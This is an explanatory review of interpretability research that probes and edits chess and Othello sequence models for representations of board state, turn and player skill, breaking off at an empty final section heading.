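# Probing sequence and video models for representations of other agents and their goals

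## Predictive models, probes and what counts as finding an agent

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal calculations contain. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way (its activations), and trains a small separate classifier to recover some fact about the input from those numbers. The method works on sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series, such as a word or a game move, and on video models, which learn to predict, fill in or generate frames. People, fictional characters and game players produce or appear in much of the training data, so researchers can probe these networks for a description of whoever is acting, such as how strong a player is, what a character believes or what a speaker wants.

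Chess shows why a network might contain such a description. If a network has to predict a weak player's next move, the best move is often a poor guess, because weak players miss it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often various programs picked the move a human actually played, using games from the online platform Lichess grouped by the players' skill ratings. Versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it play worse but did not make it play like a weak human, since every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The researchers then trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million human games from a different rating band. These reached just over 50%, and each did best on players rated close to its own band.

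A single network that predicts moves for all players therefore needs the player's strength as an input, or has to estimate it. Maia-2, a successor to Maia, takes the player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) collected more than a million positions where Maia-2's prediction changes from a blunder to the best move as the stated rating rises. Without the rating, the player's earlier moves become the main evidence of strength. A network that estimates strength from those moves will predict better, and *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found signs of such an estimate in a network trained only on the text of games.

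Earlier moves improve prediction even when the network has the players' ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4% by adding the seven previous positions, with most of the gain at low ratings. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a gain of 5.24 percentage points from the last 20 moves, in a different model and on slower games. Some of this improvement may come from seeing the last move, which people often respond to and a single position does not show, rather than from learning about the player. Better prediction is an incentive to represent a player's strength, but it does not guarantee that the network does so. The network could improve through thousands of small habits without any variable for strength, which is why researchers examine its internal representations.

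### How the networks process a sequence

Most current sequence models are transformers, and Karvonen's chess models are small examples. They take the text of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 ...") one character at a time and predict the next character. Each character's position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which is 512 numbers long in these models. The vector starts as an encoding of the character and its place in the text, then passes through a stack of layers, 8 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next character.

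Within a layer, a small feed-forward network works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Attention computes three further vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *t* with the key at each position *s* up to and including *t*, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

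output at *t* = Σₛ wₜₛ vₛ, where wₜₛ = softmaxₛ(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into weights or probabilities. A key works roughly like the label on a drawer, and the value is what the drawer contains. Kumar S's chess model has an unusually readable version of this. The 64 squares of the board supply the queries, and the last 20 moves supply the keys and values, so the calculation for each square can use the past moves relevant to it. In an ordinary sequence model, the same text positions supply the queries, keys and values.

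Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the residual stream to a memory with addresses, which attention reads from and writes to. This matters when looking for an agent because an estimate of White's strength formed at move 10 can stay at that move's positions, as keys and values, until attention reads it for a later prediction. The estimate need not be present in the residual stream throughout the rest of the game.

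A common design for video models cuts each frame, or a short stack of frames, into small patches and treats each patch as a position, so attention runs across space as well as time. Training also varies more than it does for models of symbol sequences. Learned simulators of games predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's button presses. Other models fill in hidden patches. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and their activations for the same clip differ from one step to the next. The hardest part for probing is locating a character. A name in a story sits at known positions in the text, but a figure on the screen covers several patches, moves across them and disappears behind things. A researcher has to choose which patches, layer and (in a diffusion model) step to examine before probing for anything about the figure.

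### Reading a variable with a probe

A linear probe takes the activation vector *h* from a chosen layer and position and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where *p* holds a probability for each possible answer. The researcher fits *W* and *b* on labelled examples and leaves the network itself alone. For a quantity such as a rating, the same formula without the softmax gives a linear regression. Karvonen trained one probe per square per layer, each with 13 possible answers (empty, or one of six pieces in two colours). The best set identified 99.6% of squares correctly in games that the probes had not trained on.

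A nonlinear probe puts a small network in the middle:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. This probe can recover information that the model stores in a more tangled form. It can also do some of the work itself, and that is the trouble with it.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's accuracy, even 99.6%, is meaningless without a comparison. The easiest comparison is with an untrained network of the same design. Its random weights scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe can still recover a good deal. Karvonen's probes got 74.7% of squares right from an untrained copy of the larger model, presumably in large part because many squares hold the same thing in most positions. Training the model accounts for the 25 points between that score and 99.6%.

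Random labels check the probe instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. No fact of grammar predicts those tags. A probe can learn them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. (Shuffling the labels afresh for every example would be a weaker control, because then there is no rule to memorise and even a very flexible probe fails on new data.)

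| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The extra flexibility raised the score by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the meaningless one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents the same control and measure. The control fits properties of single words best, and Belinkov notes that how to extend it to whole sentences is less clear. For agents, a reasonable equivalent would be to give each named player or character a random label, which a probe could learn only by recognising the name.

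A probe for a character's anger may detect only the word "shouted" in the input, in which case a classifier applied directly to the text would do equally well. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting test questions in a model's training data, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. It also warns that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing, since the information may be present in another form or at another layer.

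None of these controls shows that the network uses the variable. Millière and Buckner give the analogy of a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, good enough equipment could reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Jiao and colleagues found a gap between what can be decoded and what is used in a real network. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and average accuracy stayed at about 96% whatever rating they gave Maia-2. Yet on the positions they had selected, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at 1800 to 1999. When they retrained only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, the figure for the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%. The activations therefore already contained the information needed for better moves, but the probe scores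 alone would not have revealed that the simulated novice and the simulated expert play differently.

### Changing a variable with an intervention

To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the predictions change as expected. This is an intervention. The simplest kind adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αp

where *p* is the direction for, say, "my pawn on c2" and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Karvonen used it to delete a piece that the model was about to move, leaving the text of the game as it was, and then sampled five new moves. If the model relies on the information that the probe reads, its moves should now be legal on a board without that piece. In 5,000 test positions, the share of moves legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92.0% in the larger model. The edit was not clean, however. After the deletion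 of a pawn on c2, the probe readings for the other pawns became less distinct.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces some of a network's activations with ones the same network produced on another input. Millière and Buckner give a geography example. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which normally yields "Berlin". The researcher then runs the German sentence again with one component's activations swapped for the stored French ones. If the answer becomes "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to answer. The same method could be applied to agents by taking two games that differ mainly in how well White has played, copying part of the model's internal state from the game White played worse into the other, and checking whether the model then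 predicts weaker moves for White.

The choice of which part to copy is where things go wrong. Copying everything at a layer involves no choice, but it also moves everything else that differs between the two inputs. Researchers often want a smaller piece, and a popular method, distributed alignment search, learns which one. It replaces the base state *h_b* with

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where *h_s* is the state from the other input and the columns of *P* mark out the directions to copy. The method adjusts *P* until the output changes in the desired way. A search of that kind may produce an effect that the network does not produce in normal operation.

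Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a dormant pathway that normally has no influence on the output. Other researchers dispute their reading of one example. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general account. In one of their cases, a small language model judges a film review as "terrible" or "great". Copying the whole state just before the output shifts the answer, measured in log odds, exactly as far as swapping the review does, but copying a single learned direction within that state shifts it three times as far.

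Swapping one direction of the state can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state. The effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if one direction contributes 3 and the total is 1, the rest must contribute −2. The search has found a direction that the rest of the state usually counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of the whole swap instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared.

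The problem gets worse when the maps are more flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex and nonlinear. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored 100% on interchange interventions for a task that involves working out who receives something in a sentence, even though these models cannot do the task.

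A successful intervention deserves more trust if the researcher fixed a simple map beforehand, tried the same search on an untrained network, and reported the effect of copying the whole state as well as the effect of copying only part of it. By those standards, adding a probe direction, as Karvonen did, is a modest but fairly sound test, because the researcher fits the direction to the board rather than to the desired change in the moves. The researcher still chooses how much of the direction to add.

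### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, combine these checks into a definition. They start with a world *W*, an observation process α that turns the world into input data *X*, and a network that maps *X* to an output *Y*. They split the network at some internal state *Z*, so that *f₁* leads from the input to *Z* and *f₂* leads from *Z* to the output. The state *Z* contains a world model *M* if there are two simple functions, *φ₁* from the world to *M* and *g* from the activations to *M*, such that

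φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, reading the variable from the activations gives the same answer as reading it from the world. In practice *g* is usually a linear probe, *φ₁* may be a human labeller, and approximate equality is enough. The functions must be simple because, as Sutter and colleagues' result shows, almost anything would qualify otherwise.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could read it from the input. This is stricter than it sounds, because a linear function can roughly recover some facts about geography and society from counts of which words occur together. The world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output, which excludes, for example, finding sentiment inside a network trained to label sentiment. It is *causal* if it predicts how some aspect of the output changes, and *causally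 complete* in the rare case where it determines the output entirely. A world model that holds only for some inputs is *local*, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones.

Their worked example is a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers who found the neuron held it at zero, and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron therefore models one aspect of the writer's state of mind and affects one aspect of the output, without determining the exact next character.

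Transformers complicate the causal condition. A transformer's computation divides most naturally into two stages at a single layer, across all positions, but most experiments edit only the latest position. The earlier positions still hold the old information, which attention can bring back in later layers. Li and colleagues use this to explain why edits repeated over several layers tend to work better than a single edit. For the same reason, a weak effect from a one-layer edit is poor evidence that the model does not use the variable.

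### Four tests for a variable that describes an agent

A review has one writer, so it is clear whose sentiment the neuron tracks, but a chess game has two players and a novel may have dozens of characters. The criteria of Li and colleagues establish that a variable is present and has effects, but not whether it describes a particular agent. Millière and Buckner's conditions for representation, which they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, don't settle this either. They require a state to carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way that fits the task, and be capable of being wrong. The last condition is a useful check on agent variables. If a strong player opens badly, a network that estimates strength should underrate that player for a while, and its predictions should follow the mistaken estimate.

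Two of the tests below therefore come from the existing literature, and two address the problem of several agents.

| Test | A variable passes if | Typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | a simple probe recovers it on new inputs, and does better than the controls | probe the trained network, an untrained one and the raw input |
| Used | changing it changes the predictions as its meaning implies | intervene, and compare with copying the whole state |
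| Tied to one individual | it stays with the same player, character or speaker when roles change | let the other player move or the other person speak |
| Separable | a researcher can change it and leave the rest of the model's state as it was | intervene, then probe everything else |

A restaurant kitchen offers an example of each way of falling short. The handwriting on an order slip may show that the waiter is in a hurry. A visitor could learn to read this, but the cook ignores it, so the waiter's hurry is decodable but unused. A "no nuts" card on table four does affect the cooking, but if the guest with the allergy moves to table six, the card stays behind and the next person at table four gets the nut-free meal. The kitchen uses the information but ties it to a role, whoever sits at table four, rather than to an individual.

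Now suppose the waiter writes "same as Ben, but milder" beside Anna's name. The order stays with Anna whichever table she sits at, but if Ben switches from curry to soup, Anna gets soup too. Her order is tied to her but not separable from his. A slip with her full order written out would pass all four tests.

Researchers probing a model can easily miss the difference between a role and an individual. In chess, "the strength of the player to move" and "the strength of White" have the same value on every White turn, so a probe trained only on those turns cannot distinguish them. Representations can also be more or less separable, as the blurred pawns in Karvonen's experiment illustrate for chess pieces.

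The tests can also miss information that shapes a model's predictions without being stored as a separate variable. Such an implicit representation could fail the first test even if it strongly affects the predictions. A variable that passes every test still represents only one fact about an agent. To represent the agent as a bounded entity, part of the model's state would have to hold several of that agent's variables together, such as strength, beliefs and goals, so that a researcher could change or remove them as a unit.

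## Player and turn in Othello models

The best-studied network that represents a player's role was trained on the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and all trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move must pass, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

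In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its vocabulary consists of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four in the centre start full). After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that start with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

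A single move can flip discs several squares away, so a disc's colour may depend on many of the moves made since it was placed. To predict legal moves this well, the network has to track the board or use some substitute.

### Reading the colour of each disc

Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained copy of the network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. On the untrained network, it did hardly better than a linear probe, so its extra flexibility alone does not explain the improvement.

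They then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer. They compared the model's top *N* predictions with the *N* moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. So the network seemed to use a nonlinear representation of the board.

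In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
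| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

The new labels also made the interventions much simpler. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

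The squares are not perfectly separable, though. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, flipped the disc on A1 in a position where this should not have changed the legal moves. The edit also flipped the disc on B2, and the model then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. Baldwin could not say whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

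### Colour as a product

A little arithmetic explains why the linear probe failed on colour. For any one disc, let *r* be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Finally, let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = rt

| Whose disc (*r*) | Whose turn (*t*) | Colour (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
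| mover's (+1) | Black's (+1) | black (+1) |
| opponent's (−1) | White's (−1) | black (+1) |
| mover's (+1) | White's (−1) | white (−1) |
| opponent's (−1) | Black's (+1) | white (−1) |

Suppose the network stores *r* and *t* as two separate directions. A linear probe for colour then needs numbers *a*, *b* and *d* such that *ar + bt + d* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require *a + b + d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0, which add to give *d* > 0. The two white rows require *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *d* < 0, which add to give *d* < 0, so no such probe exists.

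A nonlinear probe has no such trouble, since

rt = |r + t| − 1

and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The nonlinear probes could therefore have been doing the multiplication themselves, from ingredients that the network stores linearly. Nanda's earlier write-up, *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* (2023), suggests exactly this.

The linear probe's score of 75% also fits. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would get about 76% right.

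Because *t*² is 1, the formula also gives *r = ct*. If the network had stored colour and turn linearly, a linear probe would have recovered colour easily and failed on "mine" and "yours". The pair of results therefore indicates which of the two codings the network uses. With the turn held fixed, colour is either *r* or −*r*, so a linear colour probe should work on Black's turns alone or on White's turns alone, with opposite directions. In Nanda's write-up, separate probes for odd and even moves reached near-perfect accuracy, and their directions were almost exact negatives of each other.

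Training would favour this coding because the rules are the same for both sides. Swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. A network that stores whether each disc belongs to the mover or the opponent can use one set of rules for both players. Nanda found a neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 when Black was to move, and to the reverse when White was. In the mover's terms, this is a single condition, with the opponent's disc on D1 and the mover's own on E2.

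Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own models and found that practically every head in the third and fourth layers of their eight-layer model fell into one of these two groups. They also got the same probe result, with 99.5% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" against about 76% for colour.

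### Whose turn it is

In the terms of the third test, "mine" marks the role of the player who moves next, rather than Black or White. The network computes the board afresh at each position in the text, and if a black disc stays on E6 for ten moves without being flipped, its label alternates between "mine" and "yours". Language models have similar directions for the present speaker and the other speaker.

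To follow Black through the game, the network would need to combine this variable with the turn, *t*. Baldwin trained a linear probe that read which colour moves next with more than 99% accuracy. But Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, and a transformer receives the position of every move as part of its input, so a probe for the turn may only be reading whether the move number is odd or even.

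Forced passes could separate whose turn it is from whether the move's position in the list is odd or even, provided that a pass takes up no place in the list. If White has to pass and the next entry is another Black move, Black's moves then fall in even positions. If the list instead includes a symbol for the pass, Black's moves stay in odd positions.

Accounts of the main model disagree on whether a pass has its own token. Li and colleagues describe a vocabulary of 60 squares with no symbol for a pass, while Nanda's write-up lists a 61st token for passing. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trains models on several variants of the game, counts a pass as a move. Baldwin's vocabulary also has a pass token, but Baldwin says that a pass breaks the link between whose turn it is and the length of the move list, which is true only if the pass takes up no position in the list.

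Nanda and colleagues label black discs "mine" on odd steps and white discs "mine" on even ones, so after a single unrecorded pass the labels would be the wrong way round. The effect on the overall score must be small, but their probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, when most passes happen. Some of that decline could come from wrong labels rather than from the network. The probes in Nanda's earlier write-up avoid part of the problem by leaving out the first and last five moves. Baldwin instead assigned labels by which player was actually about to move, and the probes still reached more than 97% in the later layers.

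An unrecorded pass breaks the usual match between whose turn it is and whether the move's place in the sequence is odd or even. The turn probe's accuracy on positions where the two disagree would settle which one it tracks. Baldwin's 99% is an average over all positions, and in most of them the two agree. It is also unclear which one the attention heads track, because a head that attends to every second position picks out one player's moves only until the first unrecorded pass, after which it would mix the two players' moves.

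The turn variable, or the odd-even variable that stands in for it, comes before the board in the network's calculation and helps determine whose disc is whose. Baldwin added the "black to play" direction after layer 1 in a position where White was to move. Since *r = ct*, changing the turn while the discs keep their colours should swap every "mine" and "yours" on the board. The board readings did not change at once, but over the next few layers the network built up a board close to the swapped one. In Baldwin's example, the model then gave high probability to almost exactly the legal moves for Black, along with two illegal ones. The edit still gave a fairly coherent board when Baldwin made it as late as layer 3.

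### Players without goals

The players in the main model's training games chose legal moves at random. They had no skill or style and weren't trying to win, so only colour and order of play distinguished them. Even a perfect record of who is Black would therefore contain little information about that player, and there would be no goals to find in this network.

That caution also applies to features that look strategic. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track stable discs, such as those in the corners, which the opponent can never flip again and which human players value highly. They found candidates in a network trained on random games, but the features varied between runs of their method, and they accept that these may simply track arrangements of edge and corner squares. Because the moves in the training games were random, the features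 could hardly represent a player's plan.

Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 112,000 championship games between people who were trying to win. They changed each disc in turn in each model's activations and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many others mattered too. This is expected if the model predicts strategic moves, but knowing which discs matter does not identify what a player was trying to achieve. The championship model was also worse at predicting legal moves, with an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time, and its board state was harder to decode, with nonlinear probes misreading at least 9.4% of squares.

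Baldwin came closer to testing for a player variable by adding one to the games. In a new set of 5 million games, each game had a preferred corner. The player chose the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time and otherwise moved at random. A linear probe on a model trained on these games identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy. A control probe on the original model, which had never trained on a biased game, reached 93%, because discs accumulate near the preferred corner and a probe can infer the preference from the board representation.

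With some tuning, Baldwin could edit the preference so that the top prediction moved from the top left to the top right, but the old favourite remained more likely than the other legal moves. No setting reversed the preference to the opposite corner, and stronger edits made the model give similar probabilities to legal and illegal moves. The edits also immediately changed the board readings, which recovered over the following layers. By the four tests, the preference is decodable and perhaps partly used, but Baldwin could not separate it from the board. The probe also gave one answer for the whole game, so the experiment does not show whether a network would represent Black's and White's preferences separately if they differed.

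### A board model or a collection of local rules

Some researchers doubt that Othello-GPT has a model of the board in any strong sense. It might instead predict moves using many local rules, and the board state that probes read from it might be a by-product of those rules.

If the network first works out the board and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But Nanda and colleagues themselves found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appear first. This was still true when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the discs that made each move legal. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them.

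Hazineh and colleagues found a clearer case of a network that encodes the board without using it. Their smallest model, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from the one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, but editing the encoded board did not properly change the predicted moves. A model with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer model did.

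Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the large network computes the board. Roughly, one rule in the first two layers is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is right when the move has trapped the discs on B4 and C4, but it also fires when one of them already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues found hundreds of neurons that detect particular patterns of discs, and others that respond mainly to the move number. Their best guess was that the network has only a "bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

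Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched systematically for rule-based neurons by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree used the state of the board, the last move and the latest flips to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. Trees with at most four successive questions predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given move legal. Excluding the 4×4 centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern was present, compared with 0.8% of those where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but far from complete, so the network must have other ways of predicting the same moves.

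None of this excludes a board model. A transformer almost has to work in parallel. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them beforehand, which depends on earlier flips, back to the start of the game. Working through the moves one at a time would take up to 60 steps, and the network has 8 layers. It also can't reuse the finished board from the previous move, because that board appears only in a later layer than the one that would use it. Readers replying to Lin and colleagues raised these points and noted that even an orderly program would look like a mass of local checks if run in parallel.

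The interventions are also evidence against the view that the board representation is a by-product. Nanda and colleagues repeated their intervention on positions after move 30, where the simpler rules should dominate, and still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Hazineh and colleagues found weaker effects late in the game, but they edited one layer at a time, which makes it easier for the network to restore the original board.

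Singh and colleagues tested whether the network has a second representation of the board. After layer 5, they removed the directions that the probe used for each square and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three possible answers. So the network has only one linear representation of the board at that layer, in terms of "mine" and "yours", although a linear probe cannot rule out a second, nonlinear one. Singh and colleagues' rules use the same terms, so the evidence for local rules and the evidence for a board model agree on how the network encodes the two players.

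Chawla and colleagues note that other researchers have since replicated the board result in different architectures and training set-ups, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, although any of those models might also compute the board by local rules. Their own experiments better show how general the coding is. They trained single networks on two games at once, pairing ordinary Othello with a variant that flips only the outermost two trapped discs, or with one that removes trapped discs from the board. They could use a "mine" or "yours" direction from one game to edit the board in the second game almost as well as with the second game's own direction.

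In another pair of games, the rules were identical but the second game used scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions had an average similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after the researchers rotated one set to fit the other. Random directions fitted the same way reached 0.68. The researchers also fitted a single rotation to the activations as a whole. Applying this rotation at any layer except the last made the network predict the right moves for the scrambled game from a list of ordinary moves. The network represented the board in much the same way for both games, encoding the discs from the point of view of the player about to move.

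## Player skill in chess models

Unlike the random players in the main Othello dataset, human players differ from one another in lasting ways. Someone who overlooks a threat on move 12 is more likely to overlook another on move 30, so early mistakes help predict later ones. Monroe and colleagues add that people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play, so their next move may depend on more than the current position. Skill is the easiest of these traits to study because online platforms record both players' ratings. It is a trait rather than a goal, since strong and weak players normally both try to win.

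### What an Elo rating measures

An Elo rating is a number that predicts results. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. When player A meets player B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where *R_A* and *R_B* are their ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, the figure quoted in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). After the game, A's rating changes by *K(S − E)*, where *S* is A's actual score and *K* sets the size of the step.

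The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a rating has meaning only within one pool of players. The average chess.com user is rated about 611, according to *LLM CHESS* (2025). *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (Omori and Tadepalli, 2024) reports an average of 1514 in 1.2 million games from Lichess, which uses a close relative of the Elo system. Because the two pools are separate, the gap of about 900 points doesn't measure how much better Lichess players are. As a rough guide to the scale, *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives 500 for beginners and 3000 for top professionals, and puts 2500 at the 99.6th percentile on Lichess.

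The result of a game is evidence about the gap between two players and not about their level, since a draw can be between two beginners or two grandmasters. A network that estimates level from the text of a game therefore has to use the moves.

### A probe for White's rating

Karvonen trained the chess models on 16 million Lichess games, giving them the moves but no ratings. The first probe was a regression that estimated White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, because there is little evidence of skill earlier in the game. Its average error was 150 points, only 65 points lower than the 215-point error of a probe on an untrained network.

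Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a probe can get close by always guessing near the middle of that range. The average error alone is therefore not very informative. Omori and Tadepalli's network, trained specifically to estimate ratings, had an average error of 182, apparently worse than Karvonen's probe. But their games covered a wider range of players, and always guessing the average would have given an error of 346. Their network roughly halved that error, while Karvonen's trained network improved on the untrained one by 30%.

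Karvonen then dropped the middle of the range and trained a probe to tell White players rated below 1550 from those above 2050.

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

This is much better evidence that training produced some estimate of skill. The same accuracy should not be expected for a typical player, since most players are in the range that Karvonen left out. In the untrained networks used as a baseline, the probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and Karvonen has no explanation for this.

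In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), an earlier write-up of the work, Karvonen concedes that the probe may detect something that only correlates with skill. The choice of opening is an obvious candidate. A classifier that used only the first few moves of each game would show how much of the probe's accuracy the opening could explain.

In the trained networks, skill was easiest to read at the final layer, while the board was easiest to read earlier (layer 12 of 16 in the larger model). Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and some possible moves in parallel with the players' skill, and that the skill estimate then affects which move it selects. If this guess about the mechanism is right, changing the estimate should change the quality of play.

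### Adding and subtracting skill

To test this, Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream should make the model predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. Each version of the model played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which Karvonen estimates at about 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

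| Model and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Inverting the Elo formula converts these changes to rating points. For the larger model, adding the vector corresponded to a gain of about 230 points in games that began with random moves, but only about 23 in games from the standard starting position.

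Karvonen's explanation is that the network predicts what the players in a given game would do, and players who open with random moves appear unskilled. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. The network then continues the game with weak moves, and the added vector corrects for this. Games from a standard start don't need this correction. The average rating in the training data was 1690, which Karvonen considers higher than the model's own ability, so the model may already have been playing those games about as well as it could.

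This also meets Millière and Buckner's condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Randomly chosen moves earlier in those games led the network to underestimate its own side's skill, even though no low-skill player was going to play the remaining moves. The network then played in line with that mistaken estimate.

The improvement is more convincing than the decline. Almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although Karvonen did check that over 98% of moves stayed legal. An accidental improvement is less likely. Because the vector was the same in every position, it could not have contained the good moves, so the network must already have been able to find them.

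The skill vector came from averages rather than from the probe, so its effect doesn't show that the probe's direction affects the moves. Karvonen also intervened with the probe's direction, which raised the larger model's score after random moves to 42.2%, almost as much as the skill vector did. The direction that best separates strong from weak players therefore affects the moves, and the skill estimate passes the first two tests, since it can be decoded and the model uses it.

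### Whose skill the network represents

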